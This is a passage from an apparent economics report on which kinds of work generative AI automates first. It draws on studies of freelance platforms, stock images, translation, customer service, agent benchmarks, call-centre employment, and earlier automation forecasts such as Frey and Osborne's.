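Later evidence suggests that who does the work now matters less to clients. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, collected 2.26 million Upwork contracts won by 49,610 freelancers between January 2021 and March 2026. For each quarter, they predicted how many contracts a freelancer would win from four kinds of information: hourly rate, reputation on the platform, education and past employment, and the freelancer's description of the service. They ran the prediction with every combination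 of the four and averaged how much each kind added.

After ChatGPT's release, the three kinds of information about a freelancer's ability mattered 7.8% less in translation, the most exposed field, than in unexposed fields, and price mattered 1.1% more. In the year to March 2026, the gaps were 10.1% and 1.8%. Some of the decline in the importance of ability is automatic, because the contributions of price and the three kinds of information add up to predicted demand, which fell, but the rise in the importance of price is not. Clients also shifted towards cheaper freelancers, as we would expect if they thought AI had made everyone's work more alike.

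### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The early studies cover weak models and end in 2023. Siddiq and Zhang found that the loss of contracts has grown since then. Contracts in the most exposed field fell 7% relative to unexposed fields over the whole period they studied after ChatGPT's release, and 9.6% in the last year of that period.

Raw counts for 2025 look worse. The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs* reports an independent analysis of 2.2 million Upwork posts. Writing posts fell 32% in a year, more than any other category, and translation posts fell 20%. But IT and networking posts fell 27%, and legal work, data science and marketing also shrank. The analysis has no comparison group, and because nearly every field declined, clients may be leaving the platform for reasons besides AI.

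Upwork was more optimistic, telling reporters in June 2025 that generative AI was replacing simple, repetitive work and creating demand for AI-related work (Axios, *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study*, 2025). In *In-Demand Skills 2026*, a report for Upwork, Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu (2026) add that demand for the platform's most sought-after skills is stable. This is weak evidence, because a skill that clients had abandoned would not be among the most sought after.

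Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied freelancers' clients using records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. More than half of the firms that bought work through freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing there three years later. Among the firms that had relied on freelancers most, each dollar cut from freelance spending was associated with an extra 3 cents of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Among the next most reliant group, the figure was 30 cents.

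Stevens reads the 3 cents as a large cost saving, which is probably too generous. The firms may have dropped some projects or given them to employees who use AI, and the 3 cents leaves out those employees' wages. A firm that needed a freelancer in 2022 might not have needed one in 2025 anyway. The records show that many clients stopped paying freelancers, but they don't separate creative work from programming or administration.

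Evidence from freelance platforms applies only partly to ordinary jobs. The platforms cover a small part of the labour market and mostly leave out teams and firms, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out. Results for American artists as a whole are milder. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, by Christos Makridis, compared more and less exposed artistic occupations in two national datasets and found little sign of lower earnings through 2023 and mixed results for employment. But it measured exposure to language models, and such an index could easily miss the threat image generators pose to illustrators.

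### Worse work that is good enough

Clients may choose AI over a professional even when its work is worse, because it costs much less. Suppose a café owner values a professional drawing for the menu at $200 and an AI picture at $80. An illustrator charges $150 and the AI picture costs $1, so the owner gains $50 by hiring the illustrator or $79 by using AI, and chooses AI. A restaurant chain that values the two pictures at $2,000 and $800, and would pay an illustrator $1,000, gains $1,000 from the illustrator or $799 from AI, so it hires the illustrator.

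The quality gap is the same in both cases, but the small commission goes to AI first. A benchmark that compares AI with professionals, such as GDPval, would not show this, because it measures which result is better, not how good a result the buyer needs.

Cheaper pictures can also bring in buyers who would not have paid for one before. Zhang et al. (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied a Chinese platform for commissioned art after an image model leaked online. Average prices fell, but orders and total revenue rose, and established artists benefited. Most of the new demand came from individuals with simple, "low-end" needs. Revenue rises in this way when demand responds strongly to price and clients still go to a person for the picture. Once clients can use the image generator themselves, the extra demand no longer has to go to artists.

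### Stock images and illustration

Stock image platforms sell ready-made pictures to journalists, bloggers and companies. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest, which began accepting labelled AI images in December 2022. They could compare subjects where AI images were allowed with similar subjects where the platform banned them, because it still excluded AI images from searches that involved brand names, for legal reasons.

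Where the platform allowed AI images, the number of active artists rose by 88%, and they uploaded 78% more images a month. About 23% of the artists who did not use AI left the platform. Total sales rose by 39%, but sales of images made without AI fell substantially. So the platform and buyers as a group gained, while many of the existing artists lost.

The platform charges the same for every image, so buyers can't have chosen AI images for their price. AI made images cheaper to produce, and artists who used it could offer many more of them, which made buyers more likely to find a close match. Goldberg and Lam also estimate that new images were about 2% better on average, partly because the weaker artists had left.

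Production switched to AI most completely in the smaller, niche subjects. This doesn't fit well with data availability as a predictor, since niche subjects presumably supplied fewer training pictures. It does fit an explanation based on cost, because a photographer has little reason to arrange a shoot for a picture that very few people will buy. Artists who did not use AI were displaced less in pictures of people. The platform requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears, and that is harder to obtain for a generated face.

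In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied artists on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, who did not adopt AI as a main tool. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators uploaded significantly less, while comic artists were less affected. Each panel of a comic has to match the style of the panels before it, so a comic has dependent steps that a single illustration lacks. Newer models are much better at keeping a character consistent from one picture to the next, so the effect on comic artists may only have been delayed.

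Kim and colleagues attribute the drop in illustrators' uploads partly to lost attention, measured by bookmarks on their posts. Illustrators who drew characters from series that AI users had flooded, such as Pokémon, cut back more. Because uploads are not paid work, the drop is evidence of discouragement but not direct evidence of lost income. It also complicates the economic model of Farboodi and colleagues, in which work keeps adding to the data that AI can learn from. If artists stop posting, fewer new human pictures will be available, though the existing archive may already be enough for training.

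### Translators

Translators faced competition from AI years before ChatGPT. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, compared areas of the United States by how much people used Google Translate after it became a phone app in 2010. Translator employment did worse in areas that used it more. The underlying study covers 695 local labour markets. Demand for foreign-language skills in other jobs fell as well. An employer who no longer asks a salesperson to speak Spanish, for example, has dropped a task from the job without removing the job.

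In 2010, Google Translate was far worse than a professional translator, but at about that time growth in the number of translators and interpreters almost stopped and their pay began to fall relative to the average, according to the *Financial Times*' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. More recently, the number of translators has started to fall. The *Financial Times* concludes that inferior tools often reduce demand for new work before they replace any specialist.

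Translation also shows that a task can be automated early even if its output is hard to check. A buyer who cannot read the target language can't tell a good translation from one that only sounds plausible. A very large archive of translated text and many undemanding buyers seem to have mattered more than ease of checking.

Surveys also suggest that translators are losing work. In a survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, 43% said it had reduced their income, and 77% expected it to harm their future income (The Next Web, *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI*, 2024). The last figure is a forecast, and even the reported losses are less reliable than a record of orders, because a translator who gets fewer calls may not know why.

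### Publishing, games, film and voice

Publishers Weekly's *PEN America Finds Literary Translators Underpaid, Underappreciated* reports that in January 2026 the French division of the romance publisher Harlequin stopped using many of its in-house translators and moved to AI tools, with freelance post-editors correcting the machine's draft. This is augmentation in the sense used here, because a person still edits the text, but Harlequin no longer pays many of its translators for the first draft, which was most of the job. As in the chaining model, a person remains at the end of the process, where one check covers the whole translation. The article also reports that the academic publisher Taylor & Francis announced in March 2025 that it would use AI to translate books.

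The work left for translators can be unpleasant. The UK's Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI, 2026) found that post-editors, who correct machine translations, reported lower wellbeing and were more likely to consider leaving the profession when they had unclear rates and little control over their work. If many leave, publishers will have fewer people who can spot errors in machine translations.

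Games companies automated some localisation early, for the same reasons as publishers. Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* profiles Marc Eybert-Guillon, whose firm From the Void adapts games for foreign markets and has competed with machine translation since its founding in 2020. The drop in job posts for 3D modelling suggests that clients also began to buy fewer game-style assets, though architects and advertisers hire 3D modellers too.

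If AI takes over intermediate goods first, it should automate concept sketches and storyboards early. The freelance studies can't confirm this because they group job posts by skill, and a post for an illustrator could be for a rough sketch or a finished book cover.

One well-known film example goes against the idea that AI does the preparatory work first. In July 2025, Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said the company had used generative AI to make finished footage of a collapsing building for the series *El Eternauta*, in about a tenth of the time conventional effects would have needed. He also said the series could not have afforded the scene otherwise, so AI may not have taken that work from anyone. The scene was also a bounded task, only a few seconds long and with no dialogue or performance to match.

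People still write most Hollywood scripts, partly because of a contract. American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, with AI among the main disputes, and the resulting agreement bars studios from requiring writers to use it. The continued use of human screenwriters is therefore weak evidence about what models can write, since it partly reflects the writers' bargaining power.

There is less systematic evidence on voice work. Demirci and colleagues put audio and video services in their comparison group because they thought these fields needed people. That choice was reasonable up to July 2023. Audio's share of all posts rose slightly, from 0.9% to 1.07%, and video's rose from 2.9% to 3.9%, while writing's fell from 10% to 7.9%. Siddiq and Zhang give audio and music production as an example of an unexposed field, but their ratings describe what a text model can do. Software can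 now read a script aloud in a convincing voice, so those ratings probably understate the risk to narrators.

Based on the predictors, narration for short advertisements and training videos should be automated early, because recordings are plentiful and the script supplies all the words. A recognisable voice is different because its owner can object. Video game performers in the United States struck from July 2024 until the summer of 2025, largely over AI copies of their voices and movements, and won rules on consent and disclosure. Companies can still use a synthetic voice that resembles nobody, so these rules protect well-known performers more than they protect ordinary narration work.

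### Copyright and the preference for human authors

Copyright slows automation most where the buyer wants to own the result. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not make someone the author of what an AI system produces. A studio that hopes to sell toys of a new character therefore has good reason to pay an artist to draw it, because competitors could copy a purely generated one. Ownership matters little to a blogger who needs a picture of a sunset. It also matters little for a sketch that nobody will publish, so the rule should slow the automation of final assets more than that of preparatory work.

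Developers' use of existing works for training is also disputed. American courts decide whether such copying is "fair use" partly by asking whether the new product harms the market for the original. Goldberg and Lam found evidence for both sides. AI images replace sales of images made without AI, but they also differ from the originals and give buyers more choice. If courts or lawmakers required developers to pay for training material, the archives would still exist, so the price of AI pictures might rise without changing which commissions AI takes first.

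Audience preference for human authors is hard to measure. Demand for fiction writers held steady up to 2023, which could equally reflect such a preference or the weakness of the models at the time. Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, argues that if audiences do value human-made work, reliable proof of who made it becomes economically important, because otherwise AI work can pass as human. Labels help only if buyers act on them, and on the stock image platform, sales rose even though AI images carried a label that every buyer could see.

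## Evidence from customer service

All three predictors suggest that AI should take over customer service early. Companies have recorded calls and kept chats and tickets (the written record of each case) for decades. These records are private, but the company that wants to automate the work usually owns them. Companies also write down their policies so that thousands of staff give the same answers. Most cases are short. Unlike in illustration or translation, a company can often check the result. It can see whether a refund reached the customer's account, for example, and a customer whose problem persists tends to come back.

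Support work also suits AI that handles several steps in a row. In one chat, software can identify the customer, look up the order, apply the returns policy and issue a refund, and the customer can object if the refund is wrong. Customers cannot catch every mistake, though. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, which the airline's policy did not allow. He relied on the answer, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him.

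### Four tasks in one conversation

A customer whose parcel never arrived may ask about the policy, want a replacement, be angry about the delay, and demand a refund of a delivery fee that is non-refundable under the policy. This gives the worker four tasks, which score quite differently on the predictors.

| Task | Recorded examples | Checking the result | Reasoning | Expected order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
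| Finding an answer | Very many | Compare it with the written policy | Bounded if one document settles it | First |
| Changing an account | Very many | Compare the account with its correct final state | Bounded if the policy covers the case | Early, once the software has access |
| Calming a customer | Many | Customer ratings, which are inexact | No clear end point | Uncertain |
| Making an exception | Few, and the reasons often go unrecorded | Costs may appear much later | Open | Last |

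These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Of the four, making exceptions seems the least likely to be automated. A supervisor who waives a fee considers the customer's history, the cost, and how many others will ask for the same thing. An AI system that could make exceptions would also have to deal with customers telling each other which wording works.

### What AI help did for support staff

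The best-known study of generative AI in customer service, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), measured how much the technology helped workers, not whether it could replace them. It followed 5,172 support staff of a large American company that sells software to small businesses. Most of them worked in the Philippines. They answered technical questions in chats that took about 40 minutes, mostly spent working out what was wrong. A tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 read each conversation and suggested replies and links to internal documents. Only the worker saw the suggestions, and workers followed 38% of them on average.

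The company introduced the tool in stages, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Workers on the same team got access at different times because each needed a three-hour training session, only two people could give it, and the budget limited the number of users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each worker's output after getting the tool with the change for people who did not yet have it, adjusting for experience.

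The tool raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 0.30, or about 15% of the 1.97 average. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of chats that ended with a solution hardly changed.

Output rose by 36% among the least skilled fifth of workers and did not change significantly among the most skilled fifth. New staff who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 solved problems an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months. Less skilled and newer staff probably gained more because the supplier fine-tuned GPT-3 on past chats labelled with their outcomes and gave extra weight to chats by the best performers. The model could then learn habits that good staff would struggle to put into a manual, such as when to ask another question before offering a fix. Its suggestions passed these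 habits on to beginners, but the best staff already worked in roughly the same way.

Two further results support this explanation. After the tool arrived, the weaker workers' messages became more like those of the stronger ones. When technical faults cut off the suggestions, staff who had used the tool for some months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, so they had probably learned from it. That estimate is imprecise because faults were rare.

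The quality of the best workers' service fell slightly, yet they followed more of the AI's suggestions over time. If they stop working out their own solutions, the AI's supplier will have fewer good new examples to train it on.

The study also shows that the tasks where AI helps workers most need not be the ones it automates first. Payroll and tax questions and account access made up half of all chats. The tool shortened those by about 10%, moderately rare problems by 14%, and the rarest by 11%. Models do best where data is plentiful, but even a novice knows how to reset a password. Help is therefore most useful on problems that the model has seen often enough and the worker has not. A company that wants software to handle chats without a worker would presumably start with password resets.

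Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not observe hiring or wages. They calculate that the company could have solved the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours, but better support might lead customers to ask for more of it.

The results on calming customers were better than the table above might suggest. Customers' messages became clearly more positive, and requests to speak to a manager, which had come up in about 6% of chats, fell by almost a quarter. A model can evidently supply much of the language that calms people, at least when a person sends it.

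Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested a similar tool in an experiment on Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. A chatbot already dealt with customers first and passed the problems it could not solve to human staff. Taobao gave some of these staff, picked at random, an assistant that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. They worked faster and got better ratings, but just as many of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. A company that looked only at ratings would have thought the tool was solving more problems.

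With the assistant, ratings fell for the staff who had previously been rated highest, and more of their customers contacted support again. Ni and colleagues found that these staff, who were handling several chats at once, spent longer away from each one. This fits the slight drop in quality among the best workers in the American study.

### What companies handed over

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said that customers now solved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff. The headline of Chum (2026), *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 employees"), misstates the last figure, which was an estimate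 of equivalent work.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, and Chum reports that the company needed experts for complicated cases. The assistant kept handling its chats, and by November 2025 Klarna said it was doing the work of 853 full-time staff. The many reports that treated the hiring as a retreat from AI therefore went too far.

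In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 redundancies, saying that a voice bot had cut incoming calls by 2,000 a week. The bank workers' union replied that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August, after the union went to the national workplace tribunal, the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and reversed its decision. Even the bank's own figures made a weak case for the cuts, since 2,000 calls a week is about 44 for each lost job, or roughly one working day in five if a call takes ten minutes.

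Salesforce, an American business software company, made much larger cuts. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI agents now handled about half of its customer conversations, that customers were about as satisfied with them as with people, and that support staff had fallen from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company said it had moved hundreds of the affected staff to other roles. Salesforce sells these AI agents, so Benioff's claims also promoted its product, and no outsider had access like the Australian union's.

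Several cases from 2026 cover a smaller or less clearly defined part of the work:

- **Centrica**, the owner of British Gas, announced in July that it would cut 1,300 call-centre jobs. According to مركز الاتحاد للأخبار's *شركة تُلغي مئات الوظائف.. وتبرر* (2026), it gave as its reason that customers were moving to digital channels and preferred AI. Digital channels include ordinary web forms and apps, so generative AI may account for only part of the cut.
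- **Virgin Media O2**, a British telecoms company, began giving an AI voice agent some calls about broadband faults in September. EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls* reports that these make up a small share of its calls, and that customers can still reach a person.
- **L'Oréal** kept its advisers. Issuing a discount code used to take an adviser about 15 screens and 10 minutes, and now takes one typed request, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). The 64% is the company's overall saving in handling time, and this part of it is augmentation.

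Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, found that 87% of customers think companies that use generative AI for service must offer access to a human agent. This finding does not settle whether Centrica is right, because a customer can want that option and still prefer a chatbot for submitting a meter reading.

Companies that make announcements are not typical, and surveys suggest that most companies have cut few staff. In a Gartner survey of 275 service leaders, reported in *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026), 21% said their organisations had cut human staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. If the other organisations cut no one because of AI, the average cut across all of them was about 3.5%. The share that had cut staff was 20% in an October 2025 survey that Gartner published earlier in 2026, so it barely changed in about a year, although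 models improved greatly.

These figures probably understate the change, because support centres can usually shrink without layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring would lose a sixth of its staff in about three months. In Gibson's report, 45% of leaders had a hiring freeze and only 20% used forced reductions, and Gartner found in April that 63% were shrinking their frontline staff through attrition. American payroll records show the same pattern among young workers.

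Some companies cut staff too early. In the survey that Gibson reports, 7% of leaders had rehired people after earlier reductions and another 11% planned to. One of the Gartner analysts Gibson interviewed attributes this to companies cutting staff based on what they expect from AI, before they have evidence that it can handle the volume and difficulty of the work.

### Where bounded cases end

Benchmarks of simulated customer service show more precisely which cases AI can handle. The best known is τ-bench, from Sierra, the company that built Virgin Media O2's voice agent. A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as returning part of an order. The AI agent has a written company policy and tools that read and change a database. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes only if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has told the customer everything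 required. The original version has 115 retail cases and 50 airline cases.

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, adds technical support for mobile phones. The customer controls the phone, so the agent has to talk the customer through some of the steps. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the tasks into those where the agent must make the right change and those where it must refuse because the request breaks the rules.

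*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single policy with about 700 linked documents from a fictional financial company. The agent has to find the relevant documents during the conversation, combine their information and change the customer's account correctly.

| Test | Situation | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecoms | One policy; the agent guides the customer through repairs | 99.3%, spring 2026 |
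| τ-bench, airline and retail | One policy; the agent changes bookings or orders | Over 80%, March 2026 |
| Banking, relevant documents supplied | The agent applies several linked rules | About 40%, March 2026 |
| Banking, full test | The agent must also find the rules among 700 documents | 25.5%, March 2026 |
| Banking, newer version | As above | 51.3%, December 2026 |

The telecoms score comes from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, the March figures from Sierra, and the latest banking score from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Different organisations ran the banking tests, so the comparison is approximate, but the best banking score seems to have doubled in nine months.

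In the March results on the banking cases, supplying the right documents raised the score from 25.5% to about 40%, so searching was part of the difficulty, but the best model still failed about six cases in ten. In the kind of case Sierra describes, the agent has to carry out several steps in order and later reject a customer's claim that contradicts the policy, and one skipped step leaves the account wrong. The cases are bounded, since the documents contain everything needed, but they have many steps that depend on one another.

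Sierra also found that GPT-5.2 passed 9.3% of cases on all four attempts. If every case had been equally likely to succeed, the figure would have been about 0.4% (0.255⁴). As in METR's tests of GPT-5, the model could handle certain cases fairly dependably. A bank could automate those cases if it could recognise them in advance. Otherwise it needs software that detects cases it can't handle and passes those customers to a person.

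*CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tested AI agents on business tasks, including sales and customer service. The best agents completed about 58% of tasks when the request included all the details, and about 35% when they had to ask for details over several turns. The agents were also poor at recognizing confidential information. The models of May 2025 are long out of date, so the gap between the two scores is more informative than the scores themselves.

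Real service may be harder or easier than these tests. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for real ones. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that the original still contains unsolvable tasks and averages scores in a way that makes some models look better than they are. On phone calls, Sierra found that voice agents do worse than text agents even with clear sound, and that identity checks cause most of the problems. If the agent mishears a name or an email address, every later step fails.

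### Why the remaining work gets harder

Suppose a support centre gets 1,000 contacts a day. Of these, 600 are routine and take staff 4 minutes each, and 400 are difficult and take 15 minutes each, for a total of 8,400 minutes, or 8.4 minutes per contact. If AI handles all the routine contacts, it automates 60% of contacts but only 2,400 minutes, or 29%, of the work. The average contact that reaches a person then takes 15 minutes, nearly 80% longer than before.

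The saving falls further, from 29% to 24%, if AI fails on one in ten routine contacts and a person then spends 6 minutes on each because the customer has to start again.

This arithmetic explains how a company can truthfully report that AI handles two-thirds of its chats and still need many of its staff. Salesforce's figures fit it less well, because its staff fell by about 44% while AI took half of the conversations. Either AI was taking a good share of the difficult cases or the cuts had other causes as well.

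*AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (Whitehead, 2026) reports the same change in South Africa's outsourcing industry, where managers say AI takes the routine calls and leaves people with harder problems that take longer. Training gets harder too, because new staff have usually learned on easy cases. AI suggestions could partly solve this, since they helped beginners most in the American study.

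Difficult cases may also be expensive for AI. Gartner predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each problem it resolves, which is more than many offshore workers cost today, according to Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026). The prediction may be wrong, because the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling fast. If it is right, comparative advantage would keep some work with people in low-wage countries even after AI had replaced people doing the same work in rich countries.

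### The Philippines, India and other outsourcing countries

The largest count so far gives some support to that order. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that the world's call centres employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters. Before that, it had not fallen year on year since 2009. The decline began in high-income countries. Higher wages may be the reason, but companies there may instead have adopted AI sooner or moved more of the work abroad.

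In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office and administrative work. After ChatGPT appeared, it stalled or fell while other white-collar employment kept growing. A general slump in office work cannot explain this change, but the timing alone does not prove that AI caused it.

The Philippines is the largest centre for outsourced phone work, and its outsourcing industry is still growing overall. Human Resources Director reports that the industry ended 2025 with about 1.9 million workers and expected 1.96 million by the end of 2026. These totals include back-office and IT work, so they could rise while call centres shrink. The industry has also cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million jobs to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, and the lower figure would be fewer jobs than it had at the end of 2025. Its trade association blames AI, changes in what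 buyers want and competition from other countries.

The analyst firm Cavell expects the number of human contact-centre agents worldwide to rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, and expects AI to prevent another 1.9 million jobs from being created. This forecast is hard to reconcile with Revelio Labs' count, which already shows a decline.

Evidence for India is thinner. Moneycontrol Hindi's *कॉल सेंटर वर्कर्स की जगह ले रहा AI* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Microsoft, Uber and other large companies are expanding AI customer support, and that India and the Philippines could be hit hardest. This is a judgement about risk and does not measure job losses.

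AI could also help countries compete for outsourced work. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the tool made support staff's English more fluent and more like a native speaker's, and the improvement was larger in the Philippines than in the United States. Companies that had kept support at home because of language might move it abroad if they still wanted people to do it.

Workers who lose these jobs seldom move into better-paid work. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of former call-centre workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get value from a product), or software and data. Those moves raised median pay by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

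## Forecasts of the order that failed

Most explanations of the order of automation were written after the fact, so dated forecasts are a harder test of how well people understand it. Several famous forecasts named the work machines would take over first, and nearly all got part of the order wrong. Some misjudged what AI would be able to do, while others were roughly right about that but wrong about what employers would do next.

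### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne published the best-known forecast, *The Future of Employment*, in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT. They rejected the rule that computers take over only routine work, arguing that machine learning could already automate almost any task given enough data, except those limited by three "engineering bottlenecks": perception and manipulation (such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence, and social intelligence, which covers negotiation, persuasion and care.

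Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to pick 70 occupations they felt sure about, and labelled each one 1 if machines could do all of its tasks and 0 if not. For each occupation, they took nine scores from O\*NET that relate to the bottlenecks to automation, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical classifier trained on these scores and labels then gave all 702 occupations a probability of computerisation. Occupations above 0.7 counted as high risk, and they employed 47% of American workers. Frey and Osborne thought machines could take over this work in "perhaps a decade or two", and suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline.

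When they trained the classifier on half the labels, it predicted the other half well, scoring almost 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. This showed that their judgements were consistent with the nine scores, but it could not show that they were right, because nobody yet knew which jobs machines would take.

| Occupation | Probability given in 2013 | Situation by late 2026 |
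|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 0.99 | Among the most exposed in Claude's usage records |
| Restaurant cooks | 0.96 | People still do the cooking |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 0.89 | Driverless taxis in some cities |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | AI handles many routine contacts |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | Clients buy less translation |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 0.042 | Fewer orders and weaker sales |
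| Software developers, applications | 0.042 | AI writes much of the code |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | Large drop in short commissions |

The forecasts hold up fairly well for clerical work. For other jobs, they got the order nearly backwards, ranking cooks as far more likely to be automated than translators and placing writers near the bottom.

Frey and Osborne misjudged creative work because they kept the old assumption that a programmer must state the rules, which they had dropped for most other non-routine work. They thought that a computer could generate something new without much difficulty, and that the main obstacle was stating creative values clearly enough to encode them in a program. Language models later made this unnecessary for creative work too, by learning from examples and from people's ratings. Frey and Osborne had even described a similar solution, writing that a computer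 that made subtle jokes would need a very rich database and some method of benchmarking the subtlety.

"The Future of Employment" suggests that much of a software engineer's work might soon be open to automation, and that large databases of code could eventually let algorithms learn to write programs to a person's specification. That is a good description of what happened. Yet the paper's classifier gave application developers a 4.2% probability of automation, presumably because the job scores high on originality. Most people remember the paper's probabilities rather than its argument about data.

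People also often read the 47% as a forecast of job losses, which Frey and Osborne said it was not. They left out wages, regulation and public resistance, and did not estimate how many jobs would be lost. In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics examined employment since 1999 in occupations that writers on automation had cited as vulnerable, and found little sign that job losses had accelerated. Besides extra demand and redesigned jobs, it points out that a growing population needs more of most services.

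That comparison ended before generative AI spread. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does project declines from 2024 to 2034 in three large groups where Frey and Osborne saw high risk, with office support shrinking by 3.9%, sales by 2.0% and production by 1.1%. Those declines total about 1.2 million jobs, compared with about 65 million in Frey and Osborne's high-risk category.

### Their second forecast

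In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne conceded that AI could now do much creative work that recombines existing ideas, and that any task a person can do remotely is potentially open to automation. They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to disappear, though in 2013 they had given travel agents only a 0.099 probability of automation.

They kept a reduced version of each bottleneck. People would keep relationships that depend on meeting in person, conceptual leaps in art, and physical work where mistakes are dangerous. These distinctions are still reasonable. But they also suggested that language models might be near their upper limit, because developers had already used much of the available text and training had become very expensive. Models have improved enormously since, partly by practicing on tasks whose answers can be checked,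 which requires little new human text.

Consultants made a similar mistake about timing. According to the Deseret News, McKinsey estimated in 2023 that AI would match the top quarter of people in creativity and in handling language 20 to 25 years earlier than the firm had estimated in 2017.

### The exposure indices built before ChatGPT

Between Frey and Osborne's paper and the release of ChatGPT, economists built several other indices. Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with the wording of O\*NET tasks and produced separate scores for robots, software and AI. Edward Felten and colleagues linked progress on AI benchmarks to the human abilities that each occupation uses. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored tasks for their suitability for machine learning. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* compares these indices with the 2023 ratings and with American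 wages.

| Index | Correlation with pay | Three of its five most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 | Data entry keyers, insurance underwriters, tax preparers |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) | −0.07 | Concierges, mechanical drafters, brokerage clerks |
| Webb (AI patents) | 0.27 | Marine engineers, astronomers, physicists |
| Felten and colleagues | 0.54 | Genetic counsellors, actuaries, budget analysts |
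| Eloundou and colleagues (2023) | 0.42 | Survey researchers, translators, writers |

Frey and Osborne expected low-paid work to be automated first, but the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues point towards better-paid work. The top-ranked occupations in the two lists barely overlap. The five occupations that Eloundou and colleagues rate highest include public relations specialists and animal scientists, and Frey and Osborne had given all five a probability of computerisation below 0.4.

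Some older indices agree with the newer ones. *Towards the Terminator Economy* (2024), which rates occupations with language models, found a negative correlation with Frey and Osborne's scores but a clearly positive one with Felten's. Eloundou and colleagues found mostly positive correlations with earlier measures of software and AI. Schaal reports negative relationships with Frey and Osborne, Felten, and Brynjolfsson. But the published coefficients come from one regression on all these indices and the 2023 ratings, so the negative sign for Felten may only mean that Felten's index adds nothing once those ratings are included. The disagreement with Frey and Osborne is well supported. Felten and Webb deserve some credit for having already pointed to well-paid desk work.

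Part of the disagreement also arises because the indexes cover different technologies. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) builds a new robot index from scratch. Across 332 occupations, that index correlates at 0.79 with Webb's 2019 robot index and negatively with the language-model measures. Webb's robot scores may therefore be a good guide to what robots will do. They were a bad guide to the 2020s because chatbots got good before robots did, and an index of one technology can't show which technology will arrive first.

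Frank (2023), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Shatters Models of AI and Labor*, objects to the usual practice of checking such indices against employment or wages. A technology usually changes the tasks within a job first. Some workers who can't adapt then leave or lose their jobs, and only some of those claim unemployment benefits. Frank also points out that job losses in an occupation can rise while its total employment is rising. An index could therefore be right about tasks but look wrong in the employment figures for years. This defence is fair but convenient, because it also makes a bad index very hard to catch.

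### Radiologists

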